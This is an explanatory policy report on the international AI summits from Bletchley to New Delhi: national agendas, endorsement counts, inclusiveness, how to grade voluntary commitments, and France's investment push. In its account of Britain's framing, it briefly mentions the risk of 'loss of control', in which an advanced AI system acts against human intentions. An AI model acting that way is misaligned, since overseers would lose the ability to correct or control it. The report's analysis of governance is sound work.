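# How countries use international AI safety summits: national agendas, inclusiveness and the record on commitments

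## The AI summits since 2023 and what a host controls

The AI summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence. Britain hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India have hosted since, and Switzerland will host one in Geneva in June 2027. At each summit, governments have endorsed a declaration of shared principles and intentions that is not legally binding. Companies have also made promises at the summits. The best known are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies accepted in Seoul in May 2024. "Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

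| | Bletchley Park | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 1–2 November 2023 | 21–22 May 2024 | 10–11 February 2025 | 16–21 February 2026 |
| Host | United Kingdom | South Korea, with the United Kingdom | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Official name | AI Safety Summit | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Attendance | About 100 people | Leaders online; ministers from at least 28 countries in person | Over 1,000 people from more than 100 countries | Delegations from more than 100 countries; over 500,000 attendees by the government's count |
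| Main text | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Declaration (leaders); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact |
| Endorsers | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, plus international bodies and other institutions | 86 countries and two organisations at first; later 90 and two |
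| Notable absences | Russia was not on the guest list | China attended but did not endorse; Brazil and Ireland did not endorse either | The United States and the United Kingdom attended but refused to sign | Nigeria, South Africa and Türkiye are not among the endorsers |

The attendance figures do not measure the same thing. UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to 'about 100 attendees'* (2023) reported a post in which Matt Clifford, who helped plan the Bletchley meeting, promised "around 100 attendees". All of them were invited. The Indian figure is a government claim, taken here from an exam-coaching company's summary, Vajiram & Ravi's *Delhi AI Declaration* (2026). It presumably includes members of the public who visited an exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors.

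Counts of endorsers differ mostly depending on how they treat the European Union and when they were made. For Bletchley, the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 29 names: 28 countries, including Britain, and the EU. A week later, a British minister referred to "28 governments" in a written statement, UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo by Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) on how the summits work, also gives 28, but it counts the EU and leaves out the host, so the two figures describe different groups.

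Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at Seoul, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement the next day, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Mexico and New Zealand signed the ministers' statement but were not among the 28 participants at Bletchley, so Velasco and colleagues cannot be quite right that the same 28 came to Seoul. Brazil, China and Ireland were among the 28 but are missing from the signatories in Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that the Chinese delegation was nonetheless present at the ministers' meeting.

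Countries kept endorsing the New Delhi declaration after the summit ended, so the total depends on the date of the list. The National's *New global AI declaration* (2026) gives 86 countries and two organisations as of 21 February, when India announced the text. Most headlines gave the total as 88, and some wrongly described all 88 as nations. By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) put the total at 91. The Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives "89 countries and the EU", which is the same set without the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The later list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) adds Colombia, bringing the total to 92. Because governments could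 join after the summit, an endorsement does not prove that a government took part in the discussions.

### What the host decides

The host chooses the summit's name and theme. The governments at Bletchley referred to "future international AI Safety Summits" in their declaration, but no later host used that title. France chose "Action" and India chose "Impact". India also organised its meeting under three "Sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "Chakras", or pillars, from human capital to energy efficiency. Velasco and colleagues observe that the main focus of each summit has largely followed the host's national priorities. Those priorities differ a good deal between hosts, but every host has the same power to act on them.

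The host also controls the guest list. Clifford said the number at Bletchley was kept low because of the size of the venue and the wish for a tightly focused meeting. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists 27 governments besides the British, about 45 academic and civil society bodies, 40 companies and industry groups, and seven multilateral organisations. UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that half of the industry guests had their headquarters in the United States. Britain also sorted its guests into tiers, so a country could attend the summit but be left out of the meeting that mattered most to it. All the invited governments met at ministerial level on the first day and endorsed the declaration. A smaller group met at leaders' level on the second day and agreed a separate statement on safety testing.

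Officials negotiate the declaration well before a summit begins. These negotiations are mostly hidden, but one document from the Indian summit shows part of the process. On 10 February 2026, nine days before the leaders met, EU officials sent member states a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Apart from placeholders for the number and names of the endorsers, it differs from the final text only in small points of spelling and grammar. It already followed India's seven pillars and opened with a Sanskrit maxim on the welfare of all. The EU's cover note describes the draft as "revised", so other governments may have altered an earlier version, and the document does not identify who wrote the first one. India most likely wrote it, since its themes organise the text. Whoever writes the first draft has an advantage, because everyone else must argue for changes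 or withhold a signature.

The host sets the programme, which determines who speaks, on what subjects and with whom. For the leaders' session in Seoul, the organisers planned to ask "a limited number of participants" to report on how they were carrying out their Bletchley commitments, according to the UK Government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024). France ran several tracks at once, on subjects such as culture and the future of work. India scheduled a roundtable for chief executives on the same day as the leaders' plenary. The host may also write up the result. The UK Government published the *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) as a statement in its own name.

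Finally, the host controls the event where ministers and companies make announcements. Before Bletchley, British officials asked leading developers to publish their safety policies, and seven did, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Britain used the event to launch its AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and its minister's statement to Parliament also listed a £100 million fund for AI in the life sciences. Much of the news at later summits was about money. President Macron announced nearly €110 billion in private investment pledges for France, and Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026) put the infrastructure pledges made in New Delhi at over $250 billion. Because the host controls who gets attention, companies have a reason to fit their announcements to its theme.

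### A series without a charter

The AI summits began with a meeting and never acquired a charter. Velasco and colleagues call them an "improvised sequence of summits". Most large diplomatic series developed in the opposite order. In climate policy, states first agreed a treaty, the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, and its secretariat, a permanent administrative office, now organises the yearly conferences. A government that hosts one starts with a subject, a membership and a staff already in place. The G7 has no treaty, but its members are fixed and take the presidency in a known order.

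Even the choice of host is ad hoc. A week after Bletchley, a British minister told Parliament that South Korea would co-host a "mini virtual Summit" within six months and that France would host the next in-person summit.

The summits have no founding text to define their scope, so a host that changes the subject breaks no rule. They also have no members, only invitees, whose status lapses when the summit ends. No permanent office keeps records between meetings, so an old promise stays on the agenda only if the next host or an outsider asks about it. Continuity was easier between Bletchley and Seoul, where Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, co-chaired the session that was to review what his own summit had agreed.

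A host's control is limited. It wants the major AI powers to attend and endorse the outcome, but they can refuse to endorse it, as the American and British governments did in Paris. Some work also carries over from one summit to the next. The companies in Seoul agreed to present their safety frameworks at the Paris summit, which a different government would run. The scientific assessment that Britain commissioned at Bletchley, now the International AI Safety Report, has continued since that British government left office.

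Velasco and colleagues also see a benefit in the arrangement. A head of government who can shape a summit has a reason to put prestige behind it, and negotiators can use that prestige to get commitments from others. With a strict rulebook, the summits might lose this attention. As a compromise, they propose that a core group of 15 countries and the EU set the agenda on advanced AI, while the host keeps a second track for broader questions. The memo dates from a week before the Paris summit and draws on a workshop with organisers of earlier summits. It is therefore a good source on how hosting works, but its judgement that the first two summits were successful is less independent.

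### Framing, soft power, industry and inclusion

Four ideas help to describe what governments do with this freedom.

*Framing* a meeting means choosing the problem it is said to address. This choice determines who should be invited and what counts as success. Britain announced that its guests would consider the risks of AI, "especially at the frontier of development" (UK Government, *About the AI Safety Summit 2023*, 2023). Under this framing, the few companies that build frontier models must be invited, and a shared understanding of the dangers counts as success even if nobody gains better access to the technology.

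The political scientist Joseph Nye coined the term *soft power* for getting others to want what you want through attraction and reputation, rather than force or payment. Sunak wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and his minister told Parliament that the summit had "firmly established the UK as a global leader on AI safety". The minister's statement is good evidence that the government wanted this reputation, but weak evidence that other countries agreed.

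A government has an *industrial agenda* when it aims to attract AI investment, build domestic AI firms or sell their products abroad. The infrastructure pledges in New Delhi are a clear example. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments". A government can pursue an industrial agenda openly and still care sincerely about risk or poverty.

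*Inclusiveness* causes more confusion, because speakers at the summits use the word in three senses. It can mean membership, or who attends. In this sense Paris, with more than 100 countries, was more inclusive than Bletchley, with 28. It can mean agenda, or whose problems the meeting discusses, as when France gave the future of work its own track. It can also mean access, or who gets the technology. The New Delhi Declaration has a section on "Democratizing AI Resources", which calls for AI that all countries can afford to develop and use. A summit can easily be inclusive in one sense but not another. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all attended Bletchley, but the main subject there was the risk from models that companies elsewhere were building. Higher attendance also doesn't prove that anyone has received computing power.

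### How to judge whether a promise was kept

A voluntary commitment is a promise that no law or treaty enforces, and no secretariat checks the commitments made at these summits. Finding out what happened to one means comparing its wording with the public record. Four grades are enough to describe the result, as long as evidence supports each grade.

A commitment is *kept* if the record shows that the company or government did what it promised, in full and by any date it set. The proof needed depends on the promise. A published document is enough to prove that a promise to publish it was kept. A promise to let a government institute test a model needs confirmation from the institute, or at least detailed results, because the developer's own assurance would also need to be verified.

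A commitment counts as *partly kept* when there is proof of only some of the promised action. Examples include a framework that is published late or lacks an element the company had agreed to include, and a fund that pays out only part of the sum announced.

A promise is rated *not kept* only if there is positive evidence of failure, meaning that the deadline has passed and the promised thing does not exist, or that the government or company has withdrawn the promise or acted against it. A lack of public information is enough only when the promise was to make something public. If a company promised to run internal tests and nobody outside has seen the results, it may or may not have run them.

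Cases of that kind belong under *cannot be judged*, along with promises too vague to fail. At Bletchley governments resolved "to sustain an inclusive global dialogue", and it is hard to imagine what, short of a total diplomatic rupture, would show that they had broken that promise. Some summit language is even weaker. In New Delhi the endorsers mostly "take note of" voluntary charters and platforms, which does not commit them to any further action.

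## Britain and South Korea: start with the most advanced systems

Britain justified a small first meeting by pointing to how few companies build frontier models. In *What does the future of AI look like?*, Clifford argued that any company whose systems might be dangerous should face more scrutiny than other firms. He added that companies with a narrower focus "should be free to innovate".

In its introduction to the summit, the UK Government listed two dangers: misuse, such as an attacker using AI to prepare a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control, in which an advanced system acts against human intentions. It linked both to the frontier because even developers sometimes cannot predict what a more powerful model can do. It also conceded that some narrow systems could be dangerous, so the frontier was not an exact boundary.

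A week before the summit, Sunak argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that governments had to test AI models because only the developers were doing so, and competition gave them a reason to hurry. He said that only states could properly assess a threat to national security, but that it was too early to write laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". He wanted governments to begin by agreeing on what the risks were and learning to test for them.

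A small group can also move faster. Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) describes a trade-off between including everyone and acting quickly. It calls this trade-off acute for frontier AI, because only a few rich countries and laboratories can build it but it may endanger everyone. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, attended the first day of the Bletchley summit. He wrote in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists* that the internet's designers did not foresee that people would use it to do serious harm, and that nobody held a similar meeting about it in time.

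The governments at Bletchley accepted much of this reasoning. In the Bletchley Declaration, they agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They placed a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety on developers. They also agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national safety policies, which could differ with each country's circumstances. The declaration sets no risk threshold or deadline and does not require testing, which made it easier for both the United States and China to endorse it.

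### Bletchley Park and the invitation to China

Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park because of the site's history, which let ministers present a new diplomatic role as the continuation of an old one. Alan Turing and his colleagues broke German ciphers there during the Second World War, and engineers built some of the first electronic computers for that work. In the UK government's *Iconic Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, said the location would "reaffirm our historic leadership in overseeing the development of new technologies". Baines's *The AI Safety Summit* calls the site a symbol of British soft power.

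The invitation to China was harder to defend at home. James Cleverly, then foreign secretary, confirmed it in September 2023, a week after news broke that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for Beijing. The researcher denied the allegation. Cleverly said Britain could not protect its public from AI "if we exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", HuffPost UK reported. Sunak likewise argued in October that a serious strategy had to at least try to engage every leading AI power.

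His predecessor, Liz Truss, asked him to withdraw the invitation. She wrote that Beijing treated AI as a means of state control and that no reasonable person would expect it to keep an agreement made at such a summit, according to *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* (Forrest and Devlin, 2023). She also pointed out that Britain had already decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network on security grounds. Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader, said the government's stance "smells of appeasement". Bob Seely, another Conservative critic of Beijing, broadly welcomed the invitation. He said China might watch what others were doing and then go its own way, but it made no sense to shut it out before the conversation had started.

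American policy also complicated Britain's invitation to China. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) notes that Washington had just tightened its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China, and that people expected Britain to stay close to the American position. Yet the invitation fitted Britain's own foreign policy, which called China an "epoch-defining" challenge but allowed cooperation on global problems.

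The government compromised by inviting China to the first day only. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, explained in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that Britain would discuss safety with everyone but share advances in the technology only with allies. The second day's statement on safety testing, which the UK government published, supports state-led tests of new models before release and refers to working with governments that have "aligned interests".

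The declaration required so little that China could hardly break it, which weakened Truss's point about compliance. Martin disagreed with her, arguing that rules without Beijing's signature would not be global and that leaving China out would do nothing to slow its AI development. But the compromise fit poorly with Britain's own reasoning that the states building frontier models must agree first. By that reasoning, China's absence mattered most in the session on testing those models.

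### An institute that other governments could use

Sunak announced the AI Safety Institute before the summit and launched it on the second day. It grew out of a £100 million government taskforce and kept the same chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the institute would test models before and after release and study risks ranging from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. It would also have priority access to a new supercomputer.

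The institute had a promise of access to AI models that most governments lacked. In June 2023 Sunak announced in *PM London Tech Week speech* (2023) that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. In October he promised to make the institute's work available to the world. A country without its own testers could then learn from Britain's, and the companies could cooperate without a new law.

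The institute already had partnerships with Singapore and the new American AI Safety Institute when it opened. The launch announcement also included praise from Japan, Canada and the heads of several AI companies, while Germany said more coolly that it was "interestedly taking notice". Other governments soon copied the idea. By the end of the Seoul summit, Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced their own institutes, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. Their decisions are better evidence that Britain had offered something other states wanted than supportive quotations in a host's press release, which prove little.

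### What Britain wanted for itself

Sunak was open about the economic motive. In June he told technology companies that growth was one of his five priorities and that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety". In October he said that a reputation for safe AI would attract "even more of the new jobs and investment". In the same speech he advertised Britain's tax rules, its visas for entrepreneurs and nearly £1 billion for a supercomputer. He also promised not to "rush to regulate". So Britain asked companies to accept government testing while assuring them that it would remain an easy place to do business.

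Sunak did not mention Brexit in either speech, but an earlier minister had. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), quotes Oliver Dowden, technology secretary in 2021, as saying that leaving the EU gave Britain "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". A House of Lords committee had already proposed a global summit in London on the ethical use of AI in 2018, as part of a realistic role for a country that could not match American or Chinese investment.

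Britain had more power to convene a summit than to control what followed. Ritchie and colleagues observe that it lacks America's influence over the AI industry, the EU's market power and China's economic weight. Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, saw the appeal of offering a flexible alternative to the EU after Brexit, but thought that alternative would have less influence from outside the bloc. He judged the summit a success, with results near the upper end of what had seemed plausible, but felt that other countries had "humoured as much as embraced" Britain's claim to lead.

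The United States published a detailed executive order on AI two days before the summit and announced its own institute as the meeting opened. Some commentators said it had upstaged Britain. Martin suggested that the British deadline may have pushed the Americans to act. That is possible, but he gives no evidence.

### Present harms and absent countries

Critics objected before the summit began. The Institute for Government (2023), a London think tank, noted complaints about a "narrow cast list" and a "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the word "frontier" as a moving target that leaves existing models out of regulation (Infosecurity Magazine, *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus*). Under the government's own definition, the frontier does move each time someone releases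 a better model, and a system already used to decide who gets a loan may never be near it.

Martin defended the summit but shared some of this worry. He recalled that governments had prepared for a "Cyber Pearl Harbor" that never came, while criminals and spies exploited ordinary software flaws every day. He feared that officials might repeat this mistake if they concentrate on human extinction.

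The organisers replied that other meetings already dealt with these problems and that a second summit on them would only duplicate that work. Their introduction to the summit said that misinformation, bias and mass automation were best left to national governments and to bodies such as the OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7's Hiroshima process. The UK Government also held or supported 24 events beforehand where, according to its summary, participants raised deepfakes, job losses, discrimination and autonomous weapons. Baines goes too far when she says that present threats were "conspicuous by their absence" from the declaration, which calls fairness, privacy and bias mitigation "critically important". However, the governments focused the follow-up work on frontier AI.

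This is a reasonable answer on the agenda but a weaker one on membership. The government described its side events as a way to hear "the widest range of domestic voices", but they did nothing for countries that weren't invited. The OECD, the Council of Europe and the G7 are also made up mostly of rich or European states, so a government in Africa or South Asia would usually have no seat there either. The organisers did, however, invite China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria. The meeting covered more than half the world's population, but only about one state in seven.

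Martin expected countries such as Nigeria, Brazil and India to demand a greater say in what risked looking like "an Anglo-American discussion". Chatham House thought a country without its own advanced AI might co-host the next summit. Britain instead chose South Korea, which was already a major technology producer.

### South Korea adds innovation and inclusivity

President Yoon Suk Yeol opened the Seoul summit in May 2024 by saying it would "expand the scope of discussion to innovation and inclusivity". The Seoul Declaration describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as related goals. The new theme changed the agenda more than the list of participants. CSIS reports that the organisers followed the Bletchley invitation list and again invited China only to the ministers' meeting. South Korea's foreign ministry held a separate AI Global Forum alongside the summit's second day, with mostly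 the same participants.

Some observers thought the new subjects would make the series lose what had made Bletchley distinctive. CSIS grants that this criticism "has some merit", since many other diplomatic meetings already covered innovation and inclusion. Attendance and press coverage also fell, as expected for an event billed as a "mini summit". But the most concrete results in Seoul still concerned safety. Ten countries and the EU agreed that their safety institutes would work together as a network, and companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

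Yoon also said he wanted the summit to "promote AI standards and governance at the global level". South Korean companies had a lot at stake in such standards. Samsung Electronics and SK Hynix make memory chips for AI processors, and Samsung sells phones and appliances that run AI. Naver, the country's leading search company, trains its own language models. Exporters benefit when markets apply similar rules, and South Korea was preparing its own AI law, which it would not have wanted to conflict with rules abroad.

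The wider theme probably also improved these firms' standing. At a meeting about danger alone, most of the attention goes to the American laboratories with the most powerful models. When innovation is also on the agenda, a country that makes chips, devices and online services can appear as a leading producer. Samsung and Naver accepted the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI and Google. This account of South Korea's motives is an inference from its industries and Yoon's few words on standards. The evidence for Britain's motives is much stronger, because Sunak stated them himself.

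### Britain's turn to security in 2025

Britain, by then under a Labour government, declined to endorse the main statement at the Paris summit in February 2025, although it "agreed with much of" the text, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. A spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security". Britain did sign other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cybersecurity. Five months later, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated this explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords.

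Many people suspected that Britain had refused because the United States had, since Britain was trying to stay on good terms with President Trump while he imposed tariffs on steel and aluminium. Downing Street denied this, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the decision, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners. Queen Mary University of London's *The UK in the AI regulation debate* reports that the refusal was widely seen as a reversal, since Labour had earlier planned to regulate AI.

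National security is the more convincing of the two official reasons because it fits better with what Britain had said since 2023. A lack of clarity on governance had not stopped Britain from organising and endorsing the Bletchley Declaration, which has no enforcement and few practical details. But the security concern does not explain why Britain refused to sign when it could have endorsed the text and stated its reservations. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the statement the government disagreed with. A wish to avoid a quarrel with Washington would explain the decision, but nobody has produced direct evidence of it. That wish and the security concern may both have played a part.

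Three days after the Paris summit ended, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said the new name reflected the institute's focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The announcement also presented security as a route to growth and included an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

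Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth said that its focus had been on security "from the start". The founding announcement partly contradicts them, since it listed bias and misinformation among the risks the institute would explore. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reports that Birtwistle and others objected to the institute dropping its focus on bias. In a letter to a parliamentary committee chair, Kyle (2025) replied that other programmes in his department were dealing with bias. He added that the institute would keep studying risks "from the models themselves", as well as from people who misuse them.

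Britain had therefore kept its focus on both of the dangers it put first at Bletchley, and gave much the same reason as in 2023 for leaving bias to others. The promise to stay away from freedom of speech was newer. Fortune (2025) wrote that Kyle's remarks struck "a very similar note" to US Vice President JD Vance's speech in Paris, which had put growth ahead of safety and warned against turning American AI into a tool for "authoritarian censorship". By ruling out work on speech, Britain removed one likely source of friction with Washington while keeping the institute's testing of dangerous capabilities.

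## France: investment, European autonomy and public-interest AI

France endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but its government never accepted that the dangers of frontier models should dominate the summits. *Our AI* (2024), which the Artificial Intelligence Commission's government-appointed experts gave President Emmanuel Macron that March, sets out the government's own argument most fully. Anne Bouverot, an engineer and former telecoms executive, co-chaired the commission, and Macron then made her his special envoy for the summit.

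The commission argued that a country which only uses AI from other continents depends on the countries that build it, and loses the ability to make choices that fit its own values. It thought Europe was already well on the way to this. Only ten of the world's 100 largest technology companies were European, and investment in AI was 20 times higher in the United States than in France, or three to four times higher after adjusting for wealth. But the commission called self-sufficiency an "illusion". It wanted French firms to use the best systems available, wherever they came from, while Europe built its own.

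The commission dismissed "horror scenarios" and said that today's AI systems would not end humanity. It took other risks seriously, including cyber attacks, disinformation, biased systems and the concentration of the technology in a few countries and companies. However, the British argument was about what the next generation of models might do, so the commission did not answer it by offering reassurance about today's systems.

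France also suspected that safety rules could protect the companies already in the lead. Pouget (2024), in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, gives the example of an American order that made cloud providers report when foreigners trained powerful models on their machines. The commission saw this as a way to slow foreign developers and make economic espionage easier, although the order also imposed reporting duties on American AI companies. France had its own AI company to consider, the Paris start-up Mistral, which publishes many of its models for others to run and adapt, and the French government almost stopped the EU's AI Act from passing by trying to weaken its rules for powerful systems. Pouget thought that other countries would support France only if they believed it was doing more than protecting its own firms.

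### From "Safety" to "Action"

Bouverot explained the new name in a podcast interview with the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that "safety" tended to focus attention on risks and hold people back, while "action" showed the public that governments were "not just meeting to meet". She wanted the summit to review companies' existing voluntary commitments rather than seek new ones. Governments would then move towards common standards, and companies would publish how well they met them. In principle, this could be stricter than another round of promises. She doubted that talk of frontier models and red teaming (attacking a model deliberately to find weaknesses) meant much to ordinary citizens, and preferred to discuss cancer detection, education and climate.

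The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* divides the summit's work into five tracks: public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. The work track covered training, unions and measuring AI's effects on jobs, and the culture track covered copyright and payment for artists. Safety was part of the trust track, along with cybersecurity, disinformation and discrimination.

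The summit drew roughly ten times as many people as Britain's at Bletchley, and over 700 participants worked on its five tracks from the summer of 2024. The organisers thought wider participation was necessary because, according to the press kit, only seven countries, including France, took part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 took part in none. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* observes that the larger guest list made agreement much harder but helped France attract interest and investment.

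India co-chaired the summit, sat on the steering committee and in all five working groups, and jointly led the group on global governance. Neither Britain nor South Korea had given a large developing country a part in preparing its summit. India's role fitted Macron's long-standing call for a European "third way" between Washington and Beijing. According to Pouget, India and China found France a more reliable and less judgmental partner than the United States or the EU. China had not endorsed the Seoul texts but did endorse the Paris one, which the United States and Britain refused to endorse.

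### The pitch to investors

In *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*, his speech on the first evening, Macron (2025) told his audience that they had to "choose Europe and France for AI" and that "this is exactly what this summit is about". He announced €109 billion in private investment, much of it for data centres. His main selling point was electricity. France gets about three-quarters of its power from nuclear plants and had exported some 90 terawatt-hours the year before, so it could supply new data centres without burning more fossil fuel. Macron adapted President Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill" to "plug, baby, plug". He had 35 sites ready and promised to approve projects as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame.

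The sales effort went beyond the speech. Four days before the summit, the government had published a national strategy, the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* ("Making France an AI power", 2025). On the second day, while the leaders met, thousands of entrepreneurs attended a business event at Station F, a Paris start-up centre. Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) described it as more like a technology trade show than the earlier safety meetings. OpenAI executives told Axios that in private, government leaders talked more about building data centres than about safety. OpenAI needs data centres, so it had an interest in saying this, but Macron was saying much the same in public.

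Investment in AI does not always make Europe more autonomous. Macron said the €109 billion came from both foreign and French investors. A foreign-owned data centre brings jobs and computing power to France, but its owner decides who may use it and on what terms. Macron also urged European companies to "buy European", which would do more for autonomy because it would bring customers to European firms such as Mistral.

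The environmental aim is also hard to reconcile with the effort to attract data centres. In the press kit, the organisers called AI's energy use "untenable" and asked for more frugal systems, a few pages after advertising France as a home for data centres. The two positions are compatible if a data centre in France replaces one that would have run on coal or gas elsewhere, but if it is an additional one, total energy demand rises.

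The EU made a similar pitch. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, the head of the European Commission still called Paris "the third Summit on AI safety", but she treated safety mainly as the work of past summits and said that action was "exactly what we need right now". CSIS reports that she described AI leadership as "up for grabs" and promoted Europe's supercomputers, researchers and start-ups. She also announced InvestAI, under which the Commission would add €50 billion to the €150 billion that more than 60 European companies and investors had pledged. RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* calls the result a "€200 billion investment fund", but three-quarters of that money was a private pledge.

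The EU remained a regulator. Its AI Act was already law and covered both misuse and loss of control. The organisers presented regulation as part of Europe's appeal, and Bouverot had argued in her podcast interview that one set of European rules was simpler for companies than separate rules in Germany, France and Spain. Macron put more emphasis on simplifying the rules. CSIS noted that his description of the European model of AI included copyright, creativity and protecting children but left out fundamental rights and safety, which had been central to the EU's approach since 2020.

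### The public-interest plans and what was left of them

France's other aim was to give more people a share in the technology. The argument for autonomy applies to Kenya or Chile at least as much as to France, and Macron linked autonomy to wider access on the summit's second day. The Express Tribune's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025) quotes him rejecting "any subjugation" and calling for "just and open access to these innovations for the entire planet". The commission had proposed three ways to widen access, but the governments in Paris adopted much weaker versions.

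| The commission's proposal, March 2024 | What governments adopted, February 2025 |
|---|---|
| A World AI Organization, founded by like-minded countries, to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them | No new organisation; renewed support for a UN dialogue and a UN scientific panel on AI |
| An international fund with €500 million a year for open AI services, independent research and other public-interest projects | A platform and incubator for public-interest AI, with no sum in the statement |
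| A "1% AI" rule, under which all those investing in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries | Computing power named as one of the things the platform would support, with no share or amount |

The proposals came from an advisory body, so France broke no promise by dropping them. But Bouverot had endorsed them, and in July 2024 she described help with computing, data and training for Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia as a very important part of the summit.

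By the time they issued the press kit, the organisers had decided that "one single governance initiative is not the answer" and that France should help coordinate the existing ones. They pointed to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members had agreed in September 2024 and which already provided for the dialogue and the panel. The guest list was probably another reason. The commission had imagined a coalition of like-minded countries, but the meeting included the United States, China and about 100 others, and binding standards would have had little chance there. Another problem with the 1% rule was that it would have fallen on the investors Macron was courting.

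The public-interest platform survived, with the task of sharing datasets, open models and tools that any country could reuse, and helping with training and finance. A footnote in the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive pour la population* (2025), the French version of the summit text, lists nine founding members: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia. Four of the nine are in Africa or Asia, so the platform was more than a European aid scheme. But the text gives no figure for the computing power or money a member country would receive.

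### What the Paris statement says about safety

One of the statement's six short sections deals with safety. In the English text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the endorsers agree that the benefits of AI depend on "advancing Trust and Safety". They "commend" the Bletchley and Seoul summits as "essential in progressing international cooperation on AI safety" and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". They promise to keep working on transparency and on the risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. The word "risks" appears nowhere else, and the text contains nothing comparable to the Bletchley Declaration's warning of catastrophic harm.

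When governments "note" a commitment, they record that it exists without saying whether they approve of it. Endorsing it gives it their support and makes it easier for others to ask later whether it has been carried out. A commentary published on eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade, describes noting the commitments as little better than ignoring them. Nothing in the statement changed the companies' promises, but the companies had agreed to present their safety frameworks at the Paris summit, and governments could have used the text to ask for them.

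The same commentary cites the title as another sign of lower ambition, because France called the text a "statement" rather than a "declaration". This point is less convincing, since the Élysée titled its own French translation "Déclaration". CSIS exaggerates when it says that safety "seems to have disappeared" from the official documents.

### The critics and the French reply

A month before the summit, Dennis, Clifford and colleagues welcomed the attention to sharing AI's benefits in *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, but warned that a wider agenda risked "diluting the original focus on AI safety". They asked for progress reports on the companies' frameworks, the work of the safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report.

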